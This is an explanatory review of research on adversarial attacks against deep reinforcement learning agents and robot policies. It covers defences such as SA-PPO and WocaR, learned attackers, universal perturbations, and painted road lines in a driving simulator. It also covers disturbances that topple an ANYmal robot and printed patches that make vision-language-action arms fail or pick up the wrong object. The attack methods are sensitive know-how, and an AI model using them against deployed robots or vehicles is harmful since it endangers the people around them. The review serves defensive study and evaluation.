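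Memory can help an agent under attack, because earlier observations may give clues to the true state, which the agent no longer observes. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this in a small grid world with a goal and several traps. The agent's policy was a table, not a neural network. The attacker could shift the agent's reported position by one cell, which was enough to make it repeatedly walk into a trap. A policy with a small memory, computed for this attacker, earned an almost perfect reward.

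The grid world shows that an agent can be vulnerable for two reasons. Its network may react too strongly to tiny changes in the input, or its policy may leave no margin for error, for example by taking a route right beside a trap. A smoother network fixes only the first problem.

### Limiting how far the actions can shift

The first defence built on the SA-MDP addressed the network. It rests on a bound that Zhang and colleagues proved on the return an attacker can take away:

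largest loss ≤ α × largest D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)), over all states s and all ŝ in B(s)

with α = 2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (largest reward in absolute size)

Here D is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If a false observation changes the probabilities of two actions from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3, D is 0.2.

The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is about 19,800. The discounted return must lie between −100 and 100, so an attacker can never reduce it by more than 200. The bound is therefore informative only if D stays below about 0.01 in every state. For a DQN agent, D is either 0 or 1, so the bound is useful only if no allowed change alters the agent's action in any state. The bound gives a reason to keep D small during training, but it isn't a practical guarantee.

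Zhang and colleagues did this by adding a penalty to the training objective. A PPO policy for a robot outputs an average action μ(s) and adds random noise to it. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, the penalty for each sampled state is

½ × max over ŝ in B(s) of ‖μ(ŝ) − μ(s)‖² / σ²

The penalty is the KL divergence between the two action distributions, and D can't exceed the square root of half the penalty. If the worst allowed observation moves the average action by 0.1 and σ is 0.5, the penalty is 0.02 and D is at most 0.1.

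The penalty for DQN concerns the lead of the top action a*:

max( Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*), −c ), for the ŝ in B(s) and the other action a that make it largest

It falls as a* pulls ahead of the other actions and stops falling once the lead is at least c for every allowed observation.

Each penalty requires a search for the worst ŝ. For PPO, plain gradient ascent can't start at the true observation, because the penalty is smallest there and its gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies. One adds random noise to the gradient steps. The other, convex relaxation, calculates bounds on each layer's output for any allowed input, and uses them to calculate an upper bound on the penalty. Training then lowers this bound, which the true worst case can't exceed. Convex relaxation can also prove that no allowed change to the observation alters the action at a particular step.

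They called the resulting agents SA-PPO, SA-DDPG and SA-DQN. The table gives the lowest average return under any of five attacks, with the noisy gradient method used to train SA-PPO:

| Simulated robot | PPO, no attack | PPO, worst attack | SA-PPO, no attack | SA-PPO, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 733 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

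The penalty did not lower the return agents earned when they were not under attack, and it raised that return in Humanoid. Zhang and colleagues trained each kind of agent at least 15 times, and most SA-PPO agents withstood attacks better than ordinary ones, so the improvement did not come from one lucky run.

Adversarial training had worked fairly well for image classifiers, but much less well for reinforcement learning agents. PPO agents attacked on half of their training steps hardly learned to move. Even without an attack, the hopper earned a reward of only 174, compared with 3,168 after ordinary training. In the Atari game BankHeist, a DQN agent trained with half of its frames attacked scored 1,126 normally but only 9 under a ten-step PGD attack. An SA-DQN agent scored 1,245 normally and 1,006 under the same attack.

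### Attackers that learn

In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues used PPO to train a neural network to lower the victim's return. The network receives the true observation and outputs a change to it, which the software clips to the budget. This attack, now known as SA-RL, needs no access to the victim's weights, since the attacker only has to run the victim many times.

The strongest attack from 2020 was Robust Sarsa (RS), which relies on a newly trained Q-function. It reduced the returns of ordinary agents to 268 for the four-legged Ant robot and 489 for HalfCheetah. SA-RL lowered these to −872 and −660 by making the robots run the wrong way. SA-RL also did more damage to agents with the SA-PPO defence, reducing Walker2d's return to 2,908, compared with 3,808 under RS.

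Learning such an attack is much harder when the victim plays from images, because the attacker must choose a change to each of an Atari agent's 28,224 inputs at every step. Sun and colleagues reduced the problem by noting that a false observation only changes the victim's action probabilities, and an Atari game has at most 18 actions.

Their attack, PA-AD, therefore has two parts:

1. The "director", a policy trained by reinforcement learning, decides how the victim's action probabilities should shift, for example from "up" towards "down".
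2. The "actor", which does no learning, uses the victim's gradients to find an observation within the budget that shifts them as far as possible in that direction.

Sun and colleagues proved that the director only needs to consider shifts at the outer edge of what the budget permits, because one of these is always at least as harmful as any other permitted shift. The proof assumes that the actor finds the largest shift, but a gradient search may stop short of it. PA-AD also needs the victim's weights, so some of its advantage over SA-RL comes from this extra access.

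### Defences against learned attackers

Zhang and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training the agent against it, as in RARL, but their adversary changed the agent's observations instead of applying forces. They called this ATLA, for alternating training with learned adversaries. They also tried giving the agent an LSTM, a network with memory.

In Ant, which has 111 inputs, combining the defences worked best. Under the worst of six kinds of attack, an ATLA agent had a return of only 33 without memory and 716 with it. An agent trained with the smoothness penalty alone had a return of 2,511, and one that combined ATLA, memory and the penalty had 3,765. In the hopper, which has 11 inputs, increasing the penalty alone never matched ATLA, and the heaviest penalty cut the return without an attack to 1,436. These results fit the idea that large networks need smoothing and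 that some policies also need to learn a safer way to move.

ATLA has the drawback that training the attacker uses up experience and time. Three later defences dealt with learned attackers in different ways:

- PA-ATLA, from Sun and colleagues, alternates training in the same way but uses PA-AD as the attacker.
- RADIAL trains no attacker. It calculates limits on the network's outputs for all allowed inputs and builds its training loss from them.
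- WocaR, described in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, estimates how badly an attack could end without training anyone to carry it out.

WocaR uses a second Q-function, trained towards the target

r + γ × min over a′ in A(s′) of Q(s′, a′)

where A(s′) is the set of actions that an attacker could make the agent take in the next state. This is the DQN target with a minimum in place of the maximum. If an attacker could force only two actions in s′, worth 5 and −20, the target uses −20. Convex relaxation finds A(s′), sometimes including actions that the attacker couldn't really force, so the estimate leans towards pessimism.

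The policy then learns to choose actions that score well on both the ordinary and the pessimistic Q-function. Training therefore favours a longer route around a danger, even if passing close by would be safe without an attacker. WocaR also includes the smoothness penalty, but weights it more heavily in states where the best and worst actions have very different Q-values.

The table compares these defences in Ant. Every attack could change each normalised input by up to 0.15. All the numbers come from *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*. The figures for PPO and SA-PPO match those in the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues, except in the last column.

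| Training method | No attack | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5,687 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |
| SA-PPO | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| ATLA, with memory and penalty | 5,359 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
| RADIAL | 5,076 | 3,731 | 3,188 | 1,544 |
| PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |
| WocaR | 5,596 | 4,339 | 3,822 | 3,164 |

SA-PPO and ATLA looked strong when first published. Under the PA-AD attack, SA-PPO lost all of its reward and ATLA nearly all, although the attacker could make no larger changes than before. ATLA trains its agent against a learned attacker, so the agent may have learned to handle that kind of attacker rather than every change within the size limit.

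PA-ATLA held up much better, but it was trained against the attack used in the test. WocaR's result is more convincing because it was not trained against that attack. Their returns differed by 178, which is small given that PA-ATLA's return had a standard deviation of 364 across episodes. The same four researchers developed PA-AD, PA-ATLA and WocaR, so a new attack from another group would be a more demanding test.

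Allowing an attacker to make larger changes can undo much of the protection. In the Atari game RoadRunner, an ordinary DQN agent scores about 45,500. With changes of up to 1/255, the PA-AD attack lowered this to 842, but a RADIAL agent still scored 36,310 and a WocaR agent 38,954. With changes of up to 3/255, the RADIAL agent scored 1,290 and the WocaR agent 8,239. In Pong, a much simpler game, the WocaR agent still scored 19.7 out of 21 at the 3/255 limit.

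### What a certificate can guarantee

These results all come from testing particular attacks, while a certificate is a proof that covers every attack within the budget. For agents with a few discrete actions, researchers can calculate lower and upper bounds on each action's Q-value at each step. If the top action's lower bound is higher than every other action's upper bound, no attack within the budget can change the agent's choice.

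Such a proof covers one step. If every step in an episode has one, the attacker can't change any of the agent's actions. But if the attacker can change even one action, the agent may move to a state it wouldn't normally visit, where its actions are easier to change. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* makes this objection to step-by-step certificates and adds that such certificates don't apply to continuous actions.

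Randomised smoothing takes a different approach. The defender adds random noise to each observation after the attacker has changed it, so that the true and false observations become hard to tell apart. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ in every input, a change of Euclidean length d can shift the probability of any action by at most

2Φ(d/2σ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This holds for any policy, however sensitive its network. If σ equals d, the limit is 0.38, and if σ is ten times d, it is 0.04.

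For images, this protection requires a lot of noise. A change of 0.001 in every input of an Atari observation has length 0.168. A limit of 0.04 per input would therefore require noise with a standard deviation of about 1.7, when the range from black to white is only 1. Less noise gives a weaker guarantee but leaves more of the image visible. Two groups, led by Aounon Kumar and Fan Wu, extended smoothing from classifiers to policies. According to *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, these studies mostly concern the theory of certificates, not how to train a robust agent.

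### Sensitivities that remain after training

A defence against changes of up to 1/255 per pixel does not guarantee protection against other changes. Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, examined what SA-DQN agents remained sensitive to. She used the Carlini–Wagner method to find the smallest changes that altered an agent's action, then split each change into coarse and fine patterns with a Fourier transform. The changes found for SA-DQN agents varied more gradually across the image than those for ordinary agents, which contained more fine speckle. The defence seems to have shifted the agents' sensitivity from fine patterns towards coarse ones.

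Korkmaz also blacked out one pixel at a time. For each pixel, she asked which action the agent would now choose, and how much lower that action's Q-value was in the original image. The result is a map of the pixels whose loss leads to costly mistakes. To measure how widely the harm was spread, she divided the sum of the map's values by their Euclidean length. If k pixels matter equally and the rest not at all, this ratio is √k, so its square gives a rough count of the pixels involved:

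| Game | Ordinary agent: ratio | Roughly equivalent pixels | SA-DQN agent: ratio | Roughly equivalent pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 49.8 | 2,480 | 2.0 | 4 |
| BankHeist | 38.4 | 1,475 | 4.9 | 24 |
| RoadRunner | 33.1 | 1,099 | 11.3 | 128 |
| Freeway | 53.7 | 2,887 | 20.5 | 419 |

After robust training, the harm was concentrated in far fewer pixels, often in different places. In RoadRunner, the ordinary agent was sensitive to pixels in rows its character could not visit, while the SA-DQN agent was sensitive to a column of pixels elsewhere. In BankHeist, the two agents had similar patterns, so robust training had apparently left some old weaknesses in place. Korkmaz concluded that robust training removes some fragile features and creates others.

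The ratio measures how concentrated the harm is, not its total. An agent with four sensitive pixels may be safer overall than one with thousands, unless an attacker knows which four to change. Blacking out a pixel is also usually a far larger change than SA-DQN was designed to withstand.

Korkmaz also makes the more serious claim that the Carlini–Wagner method overcomes SA-DQN within its certified limit of 1/255. An attack that changed a certified action would reveal an error in the proof or the software, but SA-DQN's certificates cover only some of the steps in a game, and an attack can succeed at the others without contradicting them. The experiment also counted changed actions rather than measuring lost return. When Zhang and colleagues attacked their most robust Atari agents with 50 steps of PGD instead of ten, the return fell no further.

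### The price of robustness

SA-PPO in Ant gave up about a quarter of its return without an attack. In December 2025, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, asked whether such losses are unavoidable. They compared ordinary policy training with training against the strongest attacker they could produce:

| Simulated robot | Ordinary: no attack | Ordinary: worst attack | Robust: no attack | Robust: worst attack |
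|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 |

Robust training raised the worst return in every case but lowered the normal return by 32 to 72 percent, which makes it a poor choice for an owner who expects attacks to be rare.

Li and colleagues argue that the conflict between performing well with and without an attacker comes from the training, not the goal. They consider only false observations that leave the best action unchanged, and under this restriction a policy exists that is best in both situations. But gradient methods improve a policy in small steps, so they can stop before reaching that policy, at a point where no small change helps.

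A strong attacker creates more of these dead ends. Suppose a robot has learned to shuffle, which is slow but hard to disrupt. To learn to run, it would have to pass through clumsy gaits that an attacker can easily upset, so every small change towards running lowers its worst-case return. The robot keeps shuffling, even if a good runner would withstand the attacker just as well.

This argument depends on the restriction. If a false position reading can hide whether a car is to the left or right of an obstacle, no policy that relies on the reading can be right in both cases, because the best action differs between them. The agent may then have to slow down or keep its distance, which lowers its performance even when nobody attacks. The 2020 theorems about trade-offs between states still apply to such cases.

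Li and colleagues propose reducing the avoidable part of the loss by adjusting the attacker's strength during training and mixing in ordinary training. They report that this method, BARPO, consistently improves on training against the strongest attacker. WocaR's results also suggest that losses as large as those in the table are avoidable, because its Ant agent earned within 2 percent of ordinary PPO without an attack. However, its HalfCheetah agent earned 15 percent less than ordinary PPO, and WocaR's developers found that giving more weight to the worst case lowers the return without an attack.

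### What a fair test requires

A policy that survives one attack may still fail against a better one. Defences should therefore be tested with new attackers that are trained against the finished policy and have a real chance to learn. In its tests on simulated robots, *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* trained 100 new attackers for each learned attack method, tuned their settings for the victim, and kept the victim's worst result.

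Testing a defence against one kind of attack is not enough, because the most harmful kind depends on the victim. In RoadRunner with a budget of 1/255, PGD reduced an ordinary DQN agent's score to 0, while PA-AD reduced it to 842. Against a RADIAL agent, PGD had almost no effect and PA-AD lowered the score by about 8,000 points. In the hopper, SA-RL harmed the PA-ATLA agent more than PA-AD did. Some attacks even help the victim. In Li and colleagues' experiments, an attack based on a critic raised the robust hopper's return from 2,101 to 3,156. At least one attack should work without the victim's gradients, to rule out gradient masking.

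A comparison of defences has to use the same budget, norm and attacker's knowledge for each one. Results at several budgets are more informative than a result at one, as RADIAL's sudden collapse in RoadRunner shows. The amount of training matters too. In Ant, PA-ATLA's return under the PA-AD attack was 2,986 after 10 million training steps but 1,765 after 7.5 million, the number of steps that WocaR used.

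Researchers also need to train each defence several times, because reinforcement learning results vary widely between training runs. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each setup in their 2021 paper, attacked all of them, and reported the one with median robustness. The standard deviations in most tables describe only how one agent's return varied between episodes, so they can't show whether a second training run would give the same result.

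Finally, results should include the return without an attack as well as the return under attack. The robust Ant agent from Li and colleagues lost only about 3 percent of its return to the worst attack, while WocaR's lost 43 percent. Yet WocaR's agent earned nearly twice as much under attack, because its return without an attack was much higher. A small percentage loss is therefore not enough to show that an agent performs well under attack.

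## Do these attacks work outside games and simulators?

Even in the fairest of these tests, the attacker has powers that few real attackers have. The attacker usually writes new numbers into the victim's input at every step, without delay, and has either the victim's weights or an exact copy of the simulator to practise in. In 2017 Huang and colleagues suggested that paint on a road might mislead a car, and Behzadan and Munir warned of drones that learn to collide with things. Wu and colleagues still cited self-driving cars, factories and healthcare as motivation for their 2025 survey. Researchers have now made a real four-legged robot lose its balance, and have made real robot arms fail by showing them a printed pattern. But the walking robot was attacked through its software, and the robot arms ran a kind of model that typically learns by imitation, so neither result quite confirms the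 warnings of 2017.

### The case against the usual threat models

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, examined more than fifty papers on defending classifiers against small changes. Goodfellow, one of the five authors, had helped start both lines of research. Nearly all the papers used the same rules: the attacker receives a random input that the model handles correctly, and may change it by at most ε. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes unnoticeable, and found no convincing example. A spammer, for example, writes the whole message from scratch. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

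Gilmer and colleagues also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the model will get the next input wrong. A defence that makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs makes this attack more successful. A defence against small changes can also protect against very little else. The best defence for images of handwritten digits had withstood every attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. It failed completely when Gilmer and colleagues altered the empty background as much as they liked and left the digit readable.

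In the paper itself, Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors' claim that a model that errs on a larger share of all possible inputs should be easier to attack. He thought it mattered more whether an attacker can find the errors easily, repeat them and use them against other models. FGSM examples make up a tiny share of all possible inputs, yet FGSM finds an error in most undefended models almost every time.

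He also wanted designers to weigh accuracy against robustness by estimating how often an attacker will be present. In one comparison of image classifiers that the paper reproduces, a defended model was the better choice only if attacks made up at least 7.1 percent of its use. The same sum works for agents. If a defence costs c points of return without an attack and saves s points under attack, it pays off once the share of episodes with an attack exceeds

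c / (c + s)

In Ant, the WocaR agent earns 91 less reward than an undefended agent when there is no attack and 5,744 more under the most harmful attack, so the defence raises average reward if more than 1.6 percent of episodes are attacked. The robust hopper that Li and colleagues trained earns 980 less without an attack and 922 more under attack, so more than 52 percent of episodes would have to be attacked. An owner therefore needs an estimate of how common attacks are, which the papers on attacking policies don't provide.

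People who work in security have more practical doubts. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that attackers mostly use simple tricks, so companies have not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. In slides for a February 2023 conference, Apruzzese and colleagues described data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and a sample of the others used tricks known for decades. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the teams in first and third place relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

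This evidence comes from web security, where attackers have many easy tricks, but there are easy ways to attack robots too. For example, a person who wants a delivery robot to fall over can push it. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues add in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that academics often attack a model in isolation, while in practice it is part of a larger system that may correct a bad output before it does harm.

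One reply is that searching for the worst case can be useful even if nobody attacks. Noise, wear and bad weather also disturb what a robot observes, and a failure that an attacker can cause with a disturbance of ordinary size might also occur by accident. Gilmer and colleagues aimed their criticism at papers that claim to improve security, and accepted that there are other reasons to study small changes. But this argument holds only if the test limits the attacker to disturbances that really happen.

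### Attacks that keep up with the game

The early attacks had weaknesses in speed and timing. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues (2021) pointed out that slow numerical searches cannot finish before the next observation arrives, and that some attacks try many altered inputs, resetting the game between tries. FGSM is fast, but it changes all four images in an Atari observation, and the agent has already stored three of them.

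They got round these problems with a universal perturbation, a single change that works on almost any observation. The attacker computes it in advance:

1. The attacker copies the victim's network, watches the victim play one game and saves every observation.
2. The attacker keeps the observations in which the choice of action seems to matter, because the softmax of the Q-values varies more than average.
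3. For each of these, the attacker checks whether the current perturbation r already changes the victim's action. If it doesn't, the attacker finds the smallest addition to r that does, and cuts the result back to the limit ε.
4. The attacker repeats this until r changes the action in 95 percent of the saved observations, or until a set number of passes is over.

In one version, r contains a different pattern for each of the four images. In another, the pattern is the same for all four, so the attacker can add it to each image as it arrives without keeping track of the order.

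The attacks targeted DQN, PPO and A2C agents playing Pong, Breakout and Freeway. With ε = 0.01, the attacks destroyed the performance of every agent except the PPO agent in Freeway. A change of that size is about two and a half steps of 8-bit brightness, so rounding would not remove it. The version with four patterns cut the return by more than half in every case once ε reached 0.004.

Preparing a perturbation for Pong took between 11 seconds and about two minutes. Adding it during play took 0.027 milliseconds, and the attacker had about 16 milliseconds per frame. FGSM was already fast enough, at 1.3 to 2.1 milliseconds, but the stored images made it difficult to use. An earlier universal method took five to seven seconds to compute its perturbation during the game, and in that time the agent received about a hundred more observations.

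These attacks worked less well on simulated walking robots. Against PPO agents for Walker2d and Humanoid, ε had to reach about 0.2 before the perturbations effectively misled the policy. Tekgul and colleagues attributed this to their method, which lowered the critic's estimate of the state's value without necessarily making the policy choose a worse action. They also tested SA-DQN agents, which are trained with a smoothness penalty to resist smaller perturbations. These agents kept a perfect score of 21 in Pong at ε = 0.01 but fell to about −21 at 0.02.

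All these victim agents learned by reinforcement, and all the tests took place in simulation. The attacker still needs the network's weights and a way to alter images in the software between the camera and the network. The researchers ruled out attackers who can rewrite the agent's memory, because such an attacker could wreck its performance without any adversarial perturbation. Similarly, an attacker who controls the camera feed could just blank it. A subtle change is useful only if the attacker needs to stay hidden, which the study assumes.

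### Painted lines on a simulated road

A fixed pattern is also a step towards attacks from outside the software, because an attacker can't repaint a road for every frame. In *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, He and colleagues (2019) tried something very close to what Huang and colleagues had imagined, painting black lines on roads in the driving simulator CARLA. A human driver would take the lines for skid marks or traces of roadworks. CARLA comes with two trained driving models that turn a camera image into steering, throttle and brake. One was trained to imitate recorded human driving, and the other by reinforcement learning, using A3C.

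The attacker can't follow a gradient from the network back to the paint, because the simulator lies in between. The only option is to paint a line, let the car drive and measure what happens, which takes 20 to 40 seconds each time. Trying every placement of two independent lines would have taken 12,960 runs, which was impractical. In a longer study, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, used Bayesian optimisation instead. This method uses the runs so far to estimate how well each untried placement would do and how uncertain that estimate is. It then tries the placement δ with the largest expected improvement

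u(δ) = E[ max(0, f(δ) − best so far) ]

where f measures how far the lines disturb the driving.

The choice of f mattered a great deal. Adding up the steering angles seems natural, but a car that swerves left and then corrects to the right ends with a sum near zero, as if nothing had happened. The best measure compared the steering in each frame with the steering on a clean road and added up the sizes of the differences. With this measure, 600 guided runs for each type of road gave these results:

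| Road | Car enters the opposite lane | Car leaves the road | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn | 100% | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| Straight | 77.3% | 9.3% | 7.5% |
| Left turn | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |

When the search used the sum of steering angles, only 9.5 percent of the runs on the right turn ended in a collision. All these runs come from a search for harmful lines, so the percentages measure how easily the search found them, not the danger from a random skid mark.

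The car steered sharply left on a right turn. When the researchers traced which parts of the image had caused this, the lines on the turn seemed to resemble the kerb or barrier of a left turn.

They also tried to send the car down a different road without an accident, which they called hijacking. This was much harder. They got the car to go straight when it should have turned right in 25.9 percent of attempts, but never got it to turn left when it should have gone straight.

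The detailed experiments focused on the driver trained by imitation. In the simpler tests, the lines caused both drivers to commit infractions, and the A3C driver committed more. But the A3C driver had already performed worse on unfamiliar roads without any attack, so this difference doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes driving policies easier to mislead.

*Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns* (2021) studies an attack on a driving policy trained with reinforcement learning. The attacker puts a pattern on an object beside the road, and while the object is in view, the car follows the attacker's plan, for example by parking itself. To design the pattern, the attacker has to learn a model of how the car and its surroundings behave. The abstract reports success in several driving scenarios but mentions no trial with a real car.

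### A four-legged robot that loses its balance

The strongest hardware evidence for policies trained by reinforcement learning comes from ETH Zurich. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked two walking controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. One was a simple controller without vision. The other also received terrain measurements and was among the most robust available. A version of it had helped a team win an underground robotics competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency.

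The attacker was another policy, trained with PPO, that could disturb the robot in three ways. It could send awkward commands for speed and turning, falsify the robot's estimate of its own orientation by up to 3 degrees, and push on its feet with up to 15 newtons. Shi and colleagues chose these limits from experience with robots in the field, and let each disturbance change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds. The attacker maximises

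E[ Σ γᵗ (−alive + bonus) ] − λ × (product of the sizes of the network's layers)

Here "alive" is 1 until the robot fails. The bonus rewards the attacker for making the robot tilt, shake or overload its joints, so that the attacker can learn before it causes its first fall. The last term stops the attacker's output from jumping when the robot's state changes only a little. Without it, the attacker learned to flip between extremes, which real sensor errors rarely do.

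The usual reward for an attacker, the negative of the victim's reward, did not work because it taught the attacker to make the robot walk badly rather than fall. Lost return is therefore a poor measure of harm for a robot like this one, whose reward consists largely of terms for following commands and moving smoothly.

With the more robust controller, no single type of disturbance made the simulated robot fall, but any two together did. On the real robot, the researchers combined false orientation readings with awkward commands, because they could not reproduce the simulated pushes. The robot lost its balance, and they stopped the test just before it fell, to protect the hardware. When they limited the orientation errors to 2 degrees, the robot stayed up. Both results matched the predictions from simulation.

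An error of 3 degrees is not unusual. Motion-capture cameras showed that the robot's own estimate was sometimes wrong by almost that much during ordinary walking on a flat indoor floor, and such errors grow on rough or slippery ground. This is good support for the claim that worst-case tests find weaknesses that matter even without an attacker. To cause an accident, however, the errors would also have to follow a harmful sequence while the robot received unhelpful commands.

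Such sequences seem to be rare. On the simpler controller, the researchers compared a learned attacker with four standard tests that pushed the robot at random, under the same limits on force. None of the random tests made it fall in 1,000 trials, while the learned attacker succeeded every time. They also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to make the simulated robot fall using a joystick. Three succeeded, and their attacks took 4 to 11.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.4 seconds for a learned attacker restricted to similar information and speed. If real attackers guess, as people from industry had told Apruzzese and colleagues, this controller was fairly safe from them.

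The team then trained the more robust controller further, with the learned attacker disturbing 5 percent of the simulated robots. New attackers could not make it fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. It also stayed balanced on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original controller quickly lost its balance, and it followed commands about as accurately as before. The benefit extended to conditions that no attacker had created, but this depends on how varied the attacks are. When the researchers separately trained the simpler controller against sideways pushes from one direction, a new attacker succeeded by pushing from the other.

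The hardware test used a real robot, but the false readings came from software. An outsider would have to break into the robot's control system to repeat the attack, and could probably use that access to switch off its motors.

### Printed patterns and robot arms

Attacks with printed patterns need no such access. In 2025 and 2026, researchers used them against vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction such as "pick up the cup" and output a robot's movements. Developers typically train these models to imitate recordings of robots that people have guided through tasks, though some add reinforcement learning afterwards. The results therefore concern neural policies in general more than deep RL.

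*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) sets out a typical threat model. The attacker can place one patch where the robot's camera will see it, but can't change the model, its training data, the robot's internal readings or the instruction. The patch may look like anything, so the threat model limits its size but sets no ε. In the black-box version, the attacker can submit images and instructions to the model and see which movements it would make. The attacker optimises the patch over many different scenes, for the same reason that Tekgul and colleagues wanted a universal perturbation.

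The largest of the hardware tests appears in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026). An industrial arm controlled by OpenVLA, an openly available model, attempted each of two tasks 50 times with a printed patch in view and 50 times without it. The patch was a square 18 centimetres wide, mounted on a rigid support so that it roughly faced the overhead camera. It lowered the success rate from 72 to 12 percent on one task and from 58 to 8 percent on the other. These drops are far too large to be chance, but some of the harm might come from having any large, unfamiliar picture in view. The right comparison would be a picture of the same size that was not designed as an attack.

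That explanation is less likely if the robot does something specific that the attacker chose. In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026), a small robot arm had instructions to pick up a toy bee, and the attacker wanted it to pick up a watch. Without a patch, the robot picked up the bee in all 15 trials. With a patch on the wall, it picked up the watch in 8 of 15. The method repeatedly updates the patch for the positions the arm reaches under the patch's influence, because a patch designed only for the normal path no longer fits once the arm leaves that path. A patch made with an earlier method succeeded in 4 of 15 trials. With so few trials, a gap at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time even if the two methods were equally good.

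These patches do not always work on other models. In the same paper's tests on variants of another model, InstructVLA, the new method redirected the robot in at most 12 percent of cases. As with image classifiers, making a robot fail seems to transfer more easily than making it do one chosen thing. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) reports that a patch made without access to the victim model caused a real robot to fail every time, wherever the patch was placed, but describes only three trials with different positions. The paper also explains that transfer to a real robot is harder than to a simulated one because the machinery smooths the robot's movements and can absorb some wrong decisions. Tests that attack a model in isolation leave out this protection.

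*One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) tested transfer more broadly, with five robot policies and four sets of tasks. Its method disturbs one model's internal signals just before the model turns them into movements, because other models may use similar signals. It places the patch relative to the objects the robot must handle, and composites it into two camera views so that the views agree.

Among policies trained by reinforcement learning, the closest counterpart is the attack on the TurtleBot3 with printable triggers. That attacker had to plant a backdoor while the robot was learning. The robot arms had no backdoor, and the attacker needed only a printer and a way to design the patch. Someone with access to the room could also make an arm fail by moving the cup or covering the camera. It is harder to make the arm pick up the wrong object that way, so an attacker has a better reason to use a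 patch for redirection than for causing failure.

### The record of real attacks

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples or by an attacker who had computed gradients. Their search covered all kinds of machine learning, so it also found no such attack on a deployed policy.

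Such an attack could have taken place without appearing in the database, which depends on somebody noticing an incident, recognising the cause and making it public. The researchers themselves asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered that they could not prove it yet. A car that leaves the road near some black lines would probably look like a car with an ordinary fault, and a company whose robot had been misled might not announce it. The search also doesn't cover later years, when printed patches began to work on real robot arms. If few companies use policies trained by reinforcement learning where strangers can reach them, there would be few incidents even if every one of those policies were easy to mislead.

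People have exploited deployed policies in public at least once, when Kellin Pelrine and other players used the ring attack against Go programs. The only harm was a lost game. Once the players knew the attack, they could use it without gradients or access to anyone's software.

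## How did the research grow, and which papers got the credit?

*Security Matters* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2018) surveyed attacks on machine learning in general and discussed only two papers on attacking reinforcement learning agents. Surveys devoted to the subject came later. Ilahi and colleagues published one in January 2020, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* appeared in March 2024, and Wu and colleagues published another in October 2025. The literature has clearly grown, although it is hard to say how fast. Histories of the subject often start with Huang and colleagues, but Behzadan and Munir published about three weeks earlier.

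### Measuring the growth

Papers on the subject are hard to count by year because the obvious search terms miss some and pick up unrelated ones. A title search for "adversarial" and "reinforcement learning" would find only one of the four papers that opened the subject in early 2017, the one by Lin and colleagues. Huang and colleagues and Kos and Song wrote "policies" instead of "reinforcement learning", and Behzadan and Munir left out "adversarial". The search would also find *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, in which the adversary represents errors in a simulator rather than an attacker. Searching full texts for "adversarial" would also bring in papers on generative adversarial networks, in which one network is trained to produce realistic images and a second to detect fakes.

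Surveys don't help much in judging the size of the field either, because their writers have a reason to describe the subject as neglected. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π*s*, called research on the security of deep RL "sparse and sporadic", which was probably fair at the time. Seven years later, Wu and colleagues still called it "comparatively limited" and said that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had written a comprehensive review of attacks and adversarial training for deep RL. Three earlier surveys contradict this, one by Behzadan and Munir, one by Ilahi and colleagues, and one from March 2024.

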